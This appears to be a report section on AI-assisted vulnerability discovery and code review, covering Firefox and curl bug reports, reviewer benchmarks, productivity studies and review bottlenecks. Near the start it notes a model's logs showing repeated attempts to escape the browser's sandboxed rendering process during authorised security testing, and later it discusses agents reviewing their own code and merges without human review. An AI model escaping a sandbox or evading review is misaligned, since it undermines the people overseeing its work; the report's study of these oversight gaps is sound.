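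Mozilla usually rates a fault as high severity based on its symptoms, such as a program using memory it has already released, without building an attack to test whether the fault is exploitable. The 180 faults are therefore serious, but an attacker would usually have to combine several to take over a user's computer.

Earlier checks had missed some of these faults for many years. One was 15 years old and another was 20. The model's logs also showed many failed attempts to escape from the restricted process that displays web pages. These attempts used a route that human researchers had used before, but Mozilla had since added a protection that stopped them.

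### From junk reports to too many good ones

Volunteers and small teams, who maintain much of the software that others depend on, have had a harder time. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a tool and library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) recalls that people sent the project so many worthless AI-written reports during 2025 and early 2026 that it stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities on 1 February. In a conference talk around that time, he also said that AI tools sometimes found flaws that other tools had missed (reported in Brockmeier (2026), *Open source security in spite of AI*).

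The reports then improved within weeks. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) dates the change to about March. According to a post quoted in *The pressure* (Willison, 2026), curl was receiving more than one report a day by late May, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. By the autumn, junk reports had almost disappeared, and every report from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent.

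The most detailed figures come from a single batch of reports. On 5 November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities to curl, with tests to reproduce them. Stenberg's post *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the maintainers' verdicts.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

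Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) correctly identified a fault, but only 11% correctly identified a vulnerability. A test can show that curl does something odd when a program combines three unusual options, but somebody still has to judge whether any real program would do that and whether it would endanger anyone. The 11% is also lower than it would otherwise have been because the maintainers had recently raised their standard for calling something a vulnerability. The one completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

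Models can also help correct a rating that is too low. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber helped show that 30 known Firefox problems were more serious than people had thought. The scanner that sent curl so many trivial reports had also found a serious vulnerability that September. In rare conditions, the flaw could have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. Curl had published only two others with so high a rating since 2021.

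The maintainers have struggled to keep up with fixes. They refused all vulnerability reports in July so that they could recover. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced that their October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including the serious one. The previous release had fixed nine. Since 26 October, people have had to report minor vulnerabilities in public, which lets more volunteers help but gives attackers a little more time to exploit them. When Stenberg wrote about the November batch, 11 of the reported bugs still had no fix. The scanner had suggested repairs for several findings, but usually a person had to work through a very long report and write the fix.

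Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla mentions long working days. Bugs that a computer can reproduce are now found so quickly that there are too few people to assess and fix them.

### How an AI reviewer works

A search like Mozilla's can take any part of the program and run for weeks. Code review has a narrower job, which is to judge one pull request before the team merges it. An AI reviewer typically works in four steps:

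1. It reads the *diff*, the list of lines that the change adds and removes. It may also read surrounding files and the project's own conventions.
2. It proposes faults. In the format that *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses, each one has a file and line numbers, a type such as security or performance, a severity, a description and sometimes replacement code.
3. It filters them. The tool in *OpenCodeReview* (2026) tries to disprove each comment and removes it only if the diff directly contradicts it.
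4. It posts the remaining comments beside the relevant lines.

In the swimming pool example, if the diff contained a check that rejects negative ages, the filter would remove a comment claiming that the check was missing. It would keep the comment about where the discount rule belongs, even if that comment was wrong, because nothing in the diff could disprove it. A stricter filter might remove good comments that depend on code outside the diff.

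To score a reviewer, researchers collect pull requests with known faults and see which comments match them. This gives the catch rate, which these papers call recall. False alarms are harder to express as a rate, since nobody can count all the wrong comments a reviewer might have made but didn't. Researchers use *precision* instead, the share of comments that match a known fault. A common summary, F1, is high only if both are high:

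**F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate ÷ (precision + catch rate)**

A reviewer that makes 20 comments and finds 4 of 10 known faults has a precision of 20%, a catch rate of 40% and an F1 of about 27%.

All faults count equally in these figures. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* therefore adds a weighted catch rate, in which a critical fault counts four times as much as a medium one, a high-severity fault twice as much and a low-severity fault half as much. A reviewer that finds the one critical fault in a change and misses four low-severity ones has an ordinary catch rate of 20% and a weighted rate of 67% (4 out of 6 points).

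Measured precision depends on how complete the list of known faults is. If a reviewer points out a real fault that nobody had recorded, the comment counts as a false alarm. The same problem affects studies of model-written tests.

### Scores for successive models

False alarms were the main weakness of AI reviewers in *SWR-Bench* (2025). Some combinations of tool and model averaged more than seven wrong suggestions per pull request. At that rate, a team with 20 pull requests a day would have to read and dismiss about 140 wrong suggestions daily.

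*OpenCodeReview* tested newer models, including two releases of Claude Opus in the same coding agent, Claude Code.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max | 23–29% | 7–8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 13% | 16% |
| OpenCodeReview with various models | 12–20% | 25–38% |

Comments from Opus 4.8 were about twice as likely to be right as those from Opus 4.6, but it caught only about half as many faults. If a set of pull requests contained 1,000 known faults and each matching comment identified one of them, Opus 4.8 would find 130 and make about 680 wrong comments. Opus 4.6 would find at least 230 but make at least 2,600 wrong comments. F1 is about 14% for Opus 4.8 and between 11% and 13% for Opus 4.6.

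The main change is that the newer model comments less readily; it is only slightly better at telling faulty code from correct code. A team tired of false alarms would probably prefer it, but a team responsible for a payment system might not. By contrast, tests written by successive Claude models became stricter.

This is thin evidence for a trend because it covers two releases in one agent, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. The comparison also comes from a team that was testing its own tool against Claude Code. That tool had higher precision with every model the team tried, which suggests that filtering and other software around the model matter a great deal.

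Published catch rates also vary widely with the faults used to test the tools. Osmani cited a rate of 82% for the review tool Greptile, about three times the best rate in the table.

Even so, the contrast with Firefox is large. At curl, 91% of the scanner's claimed vulnerabilities were real faults of some kind, while fewer than four in ten review comments matched a known fault in the best case above. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is in the direction pessimists would expect. The scanner could test its claims by running curl, but many of a reviewer's comments about design can't be tested that way.

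### Agents that review their own code

Many teams now use AI to review code. In November 2026, LeadDev, a publication for software engineers and their managers, released a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom answered every question. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. In it, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents*).

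An agent that reviews its own work may repeat its own misunderstandings, as models do when they test their own code. But 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% work in organisations that use both kinds of review.

The human reviews may not be thorough. Of the respondents, 58% said they understand the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Also, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. That removes false alarms but doesn't catch faults the tool missed.

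The survey measures practice and opinion. It includes no fault counts from respondents' code and no comparison between teams that use self-review and teams that don't, so it can't show whether self-review lets more faults through. Only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production, so most would have struggled to supply fault counts. A larger share, 30%, said their organisations track how much text their AI tools process.

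CodeRabbit also has an interest in the answer, since it sells independent review and benefits if self-review looks risky. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, said that most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review. But the company records the defects each engineer introduces, and it sends an engineer's changes back to human reviewers if that record is poor.

### Whether finding old bugs helps with new code

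The Firefox results are strong evidence that models have become much better at finding vulnerabilities, but weak evidence that checking keeps up with new code. Many of the faults had built up over years, and a better tool will find many of these when a team first uses it, however many new ones the team is adding.

Suppose a program contains 1,000 hidden faults and each month a new model finds 30% of those still hidden. The table compares a team that adds 60 new faults a month with one that adds 300.

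| | 60 new faults a month | 300 new faults a month |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first month | 300 | 300 |
| Found in the twelfth month | 65 | 300 |
| Still hidden after a year | 211 | 1,000 |

Both teams could announce the same impressive number after a month, but a year later the first has removed most of its hidden faults and the second has made no progress. The number of hidden faults eventually settles at the number added each month divided by the share found each month, which is 200 for the first team and 1,000 for the second. Real programs would probably do worse, because a model finds the easy faults first and the share it finds then drops.

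Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that "the defects are finite" and that making them easy to find helps defenders most, because attackers have always been able to spend months looking for a single flaw. If so, later searches should find fewer and fewer defects, as Mozilla hopes.

In November, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber, New AI Model Designed To Detect Software Vulnerabilities* (2026). If all 81 already existed in April, Mythos Preview's first search found 180 of at least 261 high-severity vulnerabilities, or at most 69%. If some were new, programmers had introduced them since April and Mozilla's checks had missed them.

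Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports that Firefox 159, released in late October, fixed 167 published vulnerabilities, 108 of them high severity. That is fewer than the 271 in April, but Firefox moved to a faster release schedule in September, so each version has less time to collect fixes. Mozilla also now publishes a separate notice for each memory fault it finds itself, rather than grouping them as before. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that such counts alone do not reliably measure security.

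Catch rates for new changes would be better evidence. In May, Mozilla planned to scan every patch as it entered the code and expected this to work at least as well as searching file by file. Braun and Kerschbaumer reported in their November newsletter that the team still finds and fixes bugs with leading models, but they gave no results for new patches. The curl developers also scan their own code and try to catch mistakes before each release. Outside researchers use models to look for omissions in curl's fixes too, but they have generally started only after curl announced the fixes.

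New code may also become harder to check. *The zero-days are numbered* raises the possibility, in a footnote, that AI-written programs will outgrow people's understanding, and that bugs will then grow more complex faster than models get better at finding them. The amount of new code can grow quickly. In the autumn of 2026, somebody used AI agents to turn curl's 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in about three weeks, at a stated cost of $8,600. The agents had curl's documentation and thousands of existing tests to work from. During those weeks, by Stenberg's count, the original project fixed about 200 bugs, and the copy has none of those fixes.

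Open-source records could show how long new faults survive. Each curl security notice lists the affected versions, so a researcher could separate faults in recent code from decades-old ones. If models were catching new faults sooner each year, before or soon after release, that would support the optimists better than another large count of old faults.

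## Production records: how much more is written and how much is checked

Two large studies from 2026 use records of everyday work to examine how much of the extra code teams finish and whether they find time to check it, which tests on prepared tasks can't show. One follows code on GitHub from the first line to the published release. The other measures what happens to code review when companies adopt coding agents.

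### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers and three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, write and edit files while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, work on a task alone and return a pull request.

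The economists combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on who used its Copilot tools. They paired each new user with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because many developers in the same year who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately. They compared the changes in the two developers' output. The table gives the average effect 21 to 30 weeks after a developer started using the tool. A commit is a saved set of related edits, and a release is a numbered version of a program that others can install.

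| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | about +30% |

The last column adds up the other three. Commits rise by roughly 40% with autocomplete, 140% with autocomplete and interactive agents, and 180% with all three tools. A developer using all three would write about 17 times as many lines of code as before but publish only 1.3 times as many releases.

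Developers may start using a new tool just as they begin a busy period, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. To test this, the economists looked at two products without AI. Commits jumped when developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, but the increase soon disappeared. Commits stayed about 23% higher after developers started using Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different computers. Even if busy periods caused all of that increase, they would explain only a small part of the 109% increase for interactive agents.

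Better models also seem to increase the amount of code that needs checking. Among developers who started using Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the tool's effect on commits held steady for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

The 30% estimate for releases is less certain than the figures for code. Autonomous agents can't publish a release themselves, so the estimate comes entirely from the other two kinds of tool. It also leaves out the majority of developers, who had published nothing in the weeks before they adopted a tool. Results varied between products, from a 29% rise in releases for Claude Code to almost no rise for Codex used interactively, though different kinds of developers may have chosen each product. Nobody in the study moved through all three generations, since the autocomplete users started in 2022 and the agent users in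 2025.

The data cover only public projects and don't measure the quality of the software. A developer who wrote 17 times as much code may have written much of it less concisely. Less concise code can't explain the whole pattern, though, because pull requests, like the amount of code, rose far more than releases.

### Why more code can add so little

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to a weak link. Code is useful only after somebody has organised, reviewed and prepared it for release, and AI had sped up those steps much less than it had sped up writing the code.

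Economists describe such a limit with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how well one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are worthless without right ones. Above one, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. The researchers estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage, such as code, and the human effort needed at the next. The standard formula for two inputs is:

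**output = [*w* × code<sup>*r*</sup> + (1 − *w*) × effort<sup>*r*</sup>]<sup>1/*r*</sup>, where *r* = (elasticity − 1) ÷ elasticity**

Here *w* is the weight on code, and an elasticity of 0.25 gives *r* = −3. Suppose code and human effort have equal weight, so *w* is 0.5, and a team starts with one unit of each, for an output of 1. If AI multiplies the code by eight and human effort stays the same, the bracket becomes 0.5 × 8<sup>−3</sup> + 0.5, or about 0.501. Raising that to the power −1/3 gives an output of 1.259, an increase of about 26%.

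| Code | Human effort | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.259 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.260 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.51 |

Doubling the amount of code achieves most of the increase in output possible from more code alone, and unlimited code yields almost no more output than eight times as much code. Doubling human effort as well roughly doubles the output again.

The best-fitting model gives code a weight of 0.75 rather than 0.5, but applies the formula five times between the first line of code and the release. With those values, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. Interactive agents raised them by 20%. They could exceed that limit because they also help with later steps, such as putting together a pull request.

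The 0.25 figure is weak evidence about today's checking tools. The economists fitted it to the averages for people who adopted autocomplete in 2022, and they call their model highly stylised. "Effort" in the model includes design and coordination as well as review, so a shortage of good ideas for new features could produce the same result as a shortage of reviewers. The calculation also assumes that human effort at each later stage stays fixed, but a team that writes code faster can move people from writing to reviewing.

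### Slower approval at 655 companies

Chen and Stratton (2026) measured that move in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work, and include code changes, tasks and calendar events. Because companies adopted AI at different times, the economists could compare early adopters with companies that had not yet adopted it.

They updated the study in November 2026. In a summary of the new version, Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that it covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026, and gives these changes after a firm adopted coding agents:

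| | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

An issue is a task in the company's tracking system, such as adding a feature or fixing a fault, so resolved issues are a rough measure of finished work. The 13.7% estimate is only borderline significant. Jellyfish reports that an early version of the study found no significant increase in features shipped. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article, reports that the August version found no significant increase in resolved issues. Agents may have become more useful over time, but a borderline estimate could also shrink again.

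Pull requests waited about 60% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took about 59% longer once they began. The August version had already found that a larger share of changes needed revision. Pipeline Mag adds that requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled, while pull requests stayed the same size. This suggests that first drafts got worse, although some companies had also tightened their approval rules after outages.

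People still did most of the code reviews and wrote most of the comments, even though 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI code review by November. The economists estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%.

A team that used to spend 30 hours a week writing code and 10 hours reviewing it would, after the same percentage changes, spend about 23 hours writing and 14 reviewing. Review would grow from 25% of the total to 38%. So checking has become a larger part of the work at these companies, as the pessimists expect. The calculation leaves out what the companies pay for the AI.

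### What a longer wait means

Code may be waiting longer because reviewers keep sending bad drafts back instead of approving them, though the simplest reading is that checking has fallen behind. Woodruff now describes review as a safeguard that still works under a heavy load. The day before he read the updated study, he had argued that most teams were approving the growing volume of code with little scrutiny, but he changed his mind after seeing the new figures.

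A long wait by itself supports neither reading, because a queue can grow quickly without any change in how well people review. Suppose pull requests arrive at irregular times and a team can review 10 a day. A standard formula for a simple queue gives the average time until a review is finished:

**average time in days = 1 ÷ (reviews possible per day − arrivals per day)**

With 7 arrivals a day, the average time is a third of a day. If arrivals rise by 35.7%, to 9.5 a day, the average becomes two days, six times as long, even though the reviewers are as fast and careful as before. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes how the delay can grow further when code that looked fine causes failures later, because the same senior engineers then have to repair it.

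The labour figures suggest that much of the delay was waiting time. If review labour rose by 43.4% and pull requests by 35.7%, the average pull request received only about 6% more of reviewers' time. Reviewers may have left more comments because they read more carefully or because the drafts were worse.

Companies can't easily remove the delay by hiring, because people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews, and a new engineer needs time to learn it. At one company, according to Pipeline Mag, the only person allowed to approve changes to a project could review a junior engineer's work about once a week.

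Automating the simplest approvals is another option. Wang (2026), in *Code review bottlenecks*, reports that after the software company Assembled adopted coding agents, its engineers opened more pull requests but merged only slightly more, and the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to over 16. The company then built an automated reviewer that approves low-risk changes. Wang calls the early results very promising. Such a system frees human reviewers for harder changes if it can tell which changes are low-risk, but a model can misjudge the risk.

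Releases may also lag behind code for reasons unrelated to checking. Jellyfish lists unclear requirements, design decisions and coordination between teams, and suggests that companies may have given AI mostly minor work that customers never see. In *On to the Next Bottleneck*, a survey of product and engineering leaders by the investment firm Madrona, 57% named the code review queue as a new bottleneck, but 49% named the clarity of specifications or requirements.

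Users' demand for software is limited too. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. The total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share of new apps with fewer than 10 ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. These apps had already passed whatever checks their makers and Apple applied, so faster review would not have brought them more users, unless people avoided them because they were bad.

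### Whether more faults get through

Bug reports are the closest measure of escaped faults in either study. If bug reports per developer stayed the same while pull requests per developer rose by 35.7%, reports per pull request fell by about 26%. Escaped faults can stay constant while changes increase only if a smaller share of the changes is faulty or the checks catch a larger share of the faults.

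Suppose that 20% of changes used to be faulty and the checks caught 70% of those. To keep the number of escaped faults constant as the number of changes grew, the catch rate would have to rise to 78% if the share of faulty changes stayed at 20%, or to 82% if agents' worse drafts pushed that share up to 25%. The rise in requests for changes suggests that drafts did get worse, so steady bug reports are evidence that the checking process as a whole, including people, caught a larger share of faults.

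That result is encouraging for the optimists, but it doesn't show that AI checkers improved. Engineers spent much more time on review, and the study doesn't separate the faults they caught from those caught by tests or AI reviewers. A company could keep its number of escaped faults constant for years by adding human reviewers, even if its tools didn't improve.

The bug count is also a rough measure. An estimate that isn't significantly different from zero doesn't rule out a modest rise, some faults take years to appear, and overloaded teams may report fewer of the bugs they see. Woodruff notes that the study has no data on incidents, and that companies that pay to analyse their engineering work are probably more disciplined than most.

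Evidence on failures in use is less reassuring. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, surveys technology professionals about their teams' work. Bhati notes that in its 2025 survey, teams that used more AI delivered software faster but less stably, meaning that their changes more often failed in use or required unplanned repairs. Baolin and Harvey add in *Balancing AI tensions* that engineers often used the time they saved on writing code to audit and verify it.

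The survey and the bug reports can both be right, because a team can have more failed releases and still fix them before many customers complain. The survey is also older than the latest company records and relies on people's own accounts. It compares different teams rather than following each team as it adopts AI, so struggling teams may have turned to AI more often.

### Code that nobody reviews

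Average review times can hide the changes that skip review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. The data start in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. By the end of the period, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI.

Throughout, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces. The rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of very productive people seem to account for it. Among those who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%.

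Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code, whether or not AI had helped to write it. At the companies in Chen and Stratton's study, by contrast, comments per line must have risen by roughly 30%, because lines of code rose only slightly faster than pull requests. AI developers may trust agents more than other companies do, or discuss more of their work outside GitHub. Either way, the careful reviewing at Jellyfish's customers may not be typical of the companies that build AI, which matters for the risks described at the start of this report.

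Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined a small sample from May and June 2026, made up of 230 pull requests that agents had written and teams had merged in established public projects. GitHub showed no human reviewer on 44.3% of them. People had reviewed 87.5% of the pull requests from the coding tool Cursor but only 33.3% of those from Claude Code. Half of the Codex pull requests were merged within 11 minutes, which leaves little time to read anything but a small change carefully. Some developers may have read the code while the agent was writing it, which GitHub would not record.

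Companies that sell engineering software report larger changes than the academic studies do. NetForemost quotes figures from the analytics company Faros showing that median review time rose by 441% under high AI adoption and that 31% more pull requests were merged without human review. The 31% is a rise in the number of unreviewed pull requests, so their share fell if the total rose by more than 31%.

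Larridin cites data from another such company, LinearB, on 8.1 million pull requests. At the 75th percentile, pull requests from agents waited 1,055 minutes for a reviewer, compared with 201 minutes for those written without AI. Teams may give agents less urgent work, so AI may not have caused the whole difference. Larridin also cites CircleCI, whose service automatically builds and tests code. For the median team, activity on unfinished features rose by 15% in a year, while activity on the main version of the code fell by 7%. That fits the pattern on GitHub, but all of these companies sell products that they say help with the problem.

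### Two projections for 2031

Woodruff also reports that Chen and Stratton used their model to simulate the next five years. If review continues at its present pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%, to 2.8 times the level in the first case.

These scenarios are not forecasts. The first levels off for the same reason that unlimited code adds so little in the earlier formula. The second assumes that companies find a way to review code much faster, but it doesn't establish that AI reviewers could make this possible, and they have been far from reliable so far. A small error in the modeled relationship between output and review would also grow over five years.

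The difference still gives companies a strong financial reason to speed up review. They could make changes smaller, write better tests and give reviewers tools that help them understand code faster. They could also let a model approve another model's work, or reward teams for merging quickly. Woodruff worries that both approaches shorten the time to approval, so managers who watch only that number can't tell them apart.

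Some companies already reward volume. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied one that had committed in mid-2025 to doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Engineers can meet such a target by splitting work into smaller pieces or by approving each other's changes after a quick glance. A company would have to trace failures back to the changes that caused them to find out whether faster approval lets more faults through. Few respondents in LeadDev's survey said their organisations track such failures.
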